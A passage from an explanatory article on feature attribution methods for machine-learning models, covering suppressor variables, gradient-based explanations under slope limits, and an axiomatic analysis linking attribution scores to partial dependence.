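Specifying what a contribution score should measure also matters for models as simple as a weighted sum. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, and another records only the noise. A model can recover the signal by subtracting the second reading from the first. The second sensor then affects the output, although its readings are statistically unrelated to the signal. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises popular methods, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, for giving importance to suppressors. That is a mistake if the scores are meant to show which measurements are related to the signal, but not if they are meant to show what the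 model uses.

Developers can also restrict the model instead of the question. If the slope of g can change by at most 6 for each unit of x, a slope of −2 at x = 1 guarantees that the output keeps falling at least until x reaches 1⅓. Such a limit makes the gradient a much stronger explanation, but someone has to show that the limit holds.

### Rebuilding the axioms

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) think the usual axioms are too restrictive. They consider methods that are complete and linear, give zero to features that never affect the output, and don't react sharply to small changes in the model. They proved that for a smooth model, any such method gives scores close to each feature's slope multiplied by its distance from the baseline. The scores equal these products if the model is a weighted sum. They can differ more as the model curves more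 or has more features, so the result only weakly constrains the scores for a large network.

One approach assumes only linearity and starts from a simple function that outputs 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. With two features, the box is a rectangle. If a feature's value falls within the rectangle's range for that feature, its score is the rectangle's width in the other direction; otherwise its score is 0. A continuous model is approximately a sum of many small boxes, each multiplied by the model's output there. By linearity, adding up the boxes' scores, multiplied by the same outputs, gives the contributions for the whole model.

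For inputs between 0 and 1, x₁'s contribution is the average output when x₁ keeps its actual value and x₂ varies evenly over its range. Statisticians already knew this quantity as partial dependence. If a model ignores x₂ and outputs x₁, x₂ still gets a contribution of ½, the model's average output. Subtracting that average from every contribution would fix this case. With a single input, the method returns the model's output, so the input's contribution is 1 for both f and g, as before.

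But theirs is only one choice of starting scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also point out that any linear method whose contributions change smoothly with the model amounts to a weighted combination of the model's outputs at different inputs. Someone with a specific question can therefore choose weights to match it. To measure the effect of small changes around x = 1, for example, one could subtract the output at 0.9 from the output at 1.1, which gives 0.2 for f and −0.4 for g. These numbers have the right signs, but they no longer add up to the output minus the baseline output.
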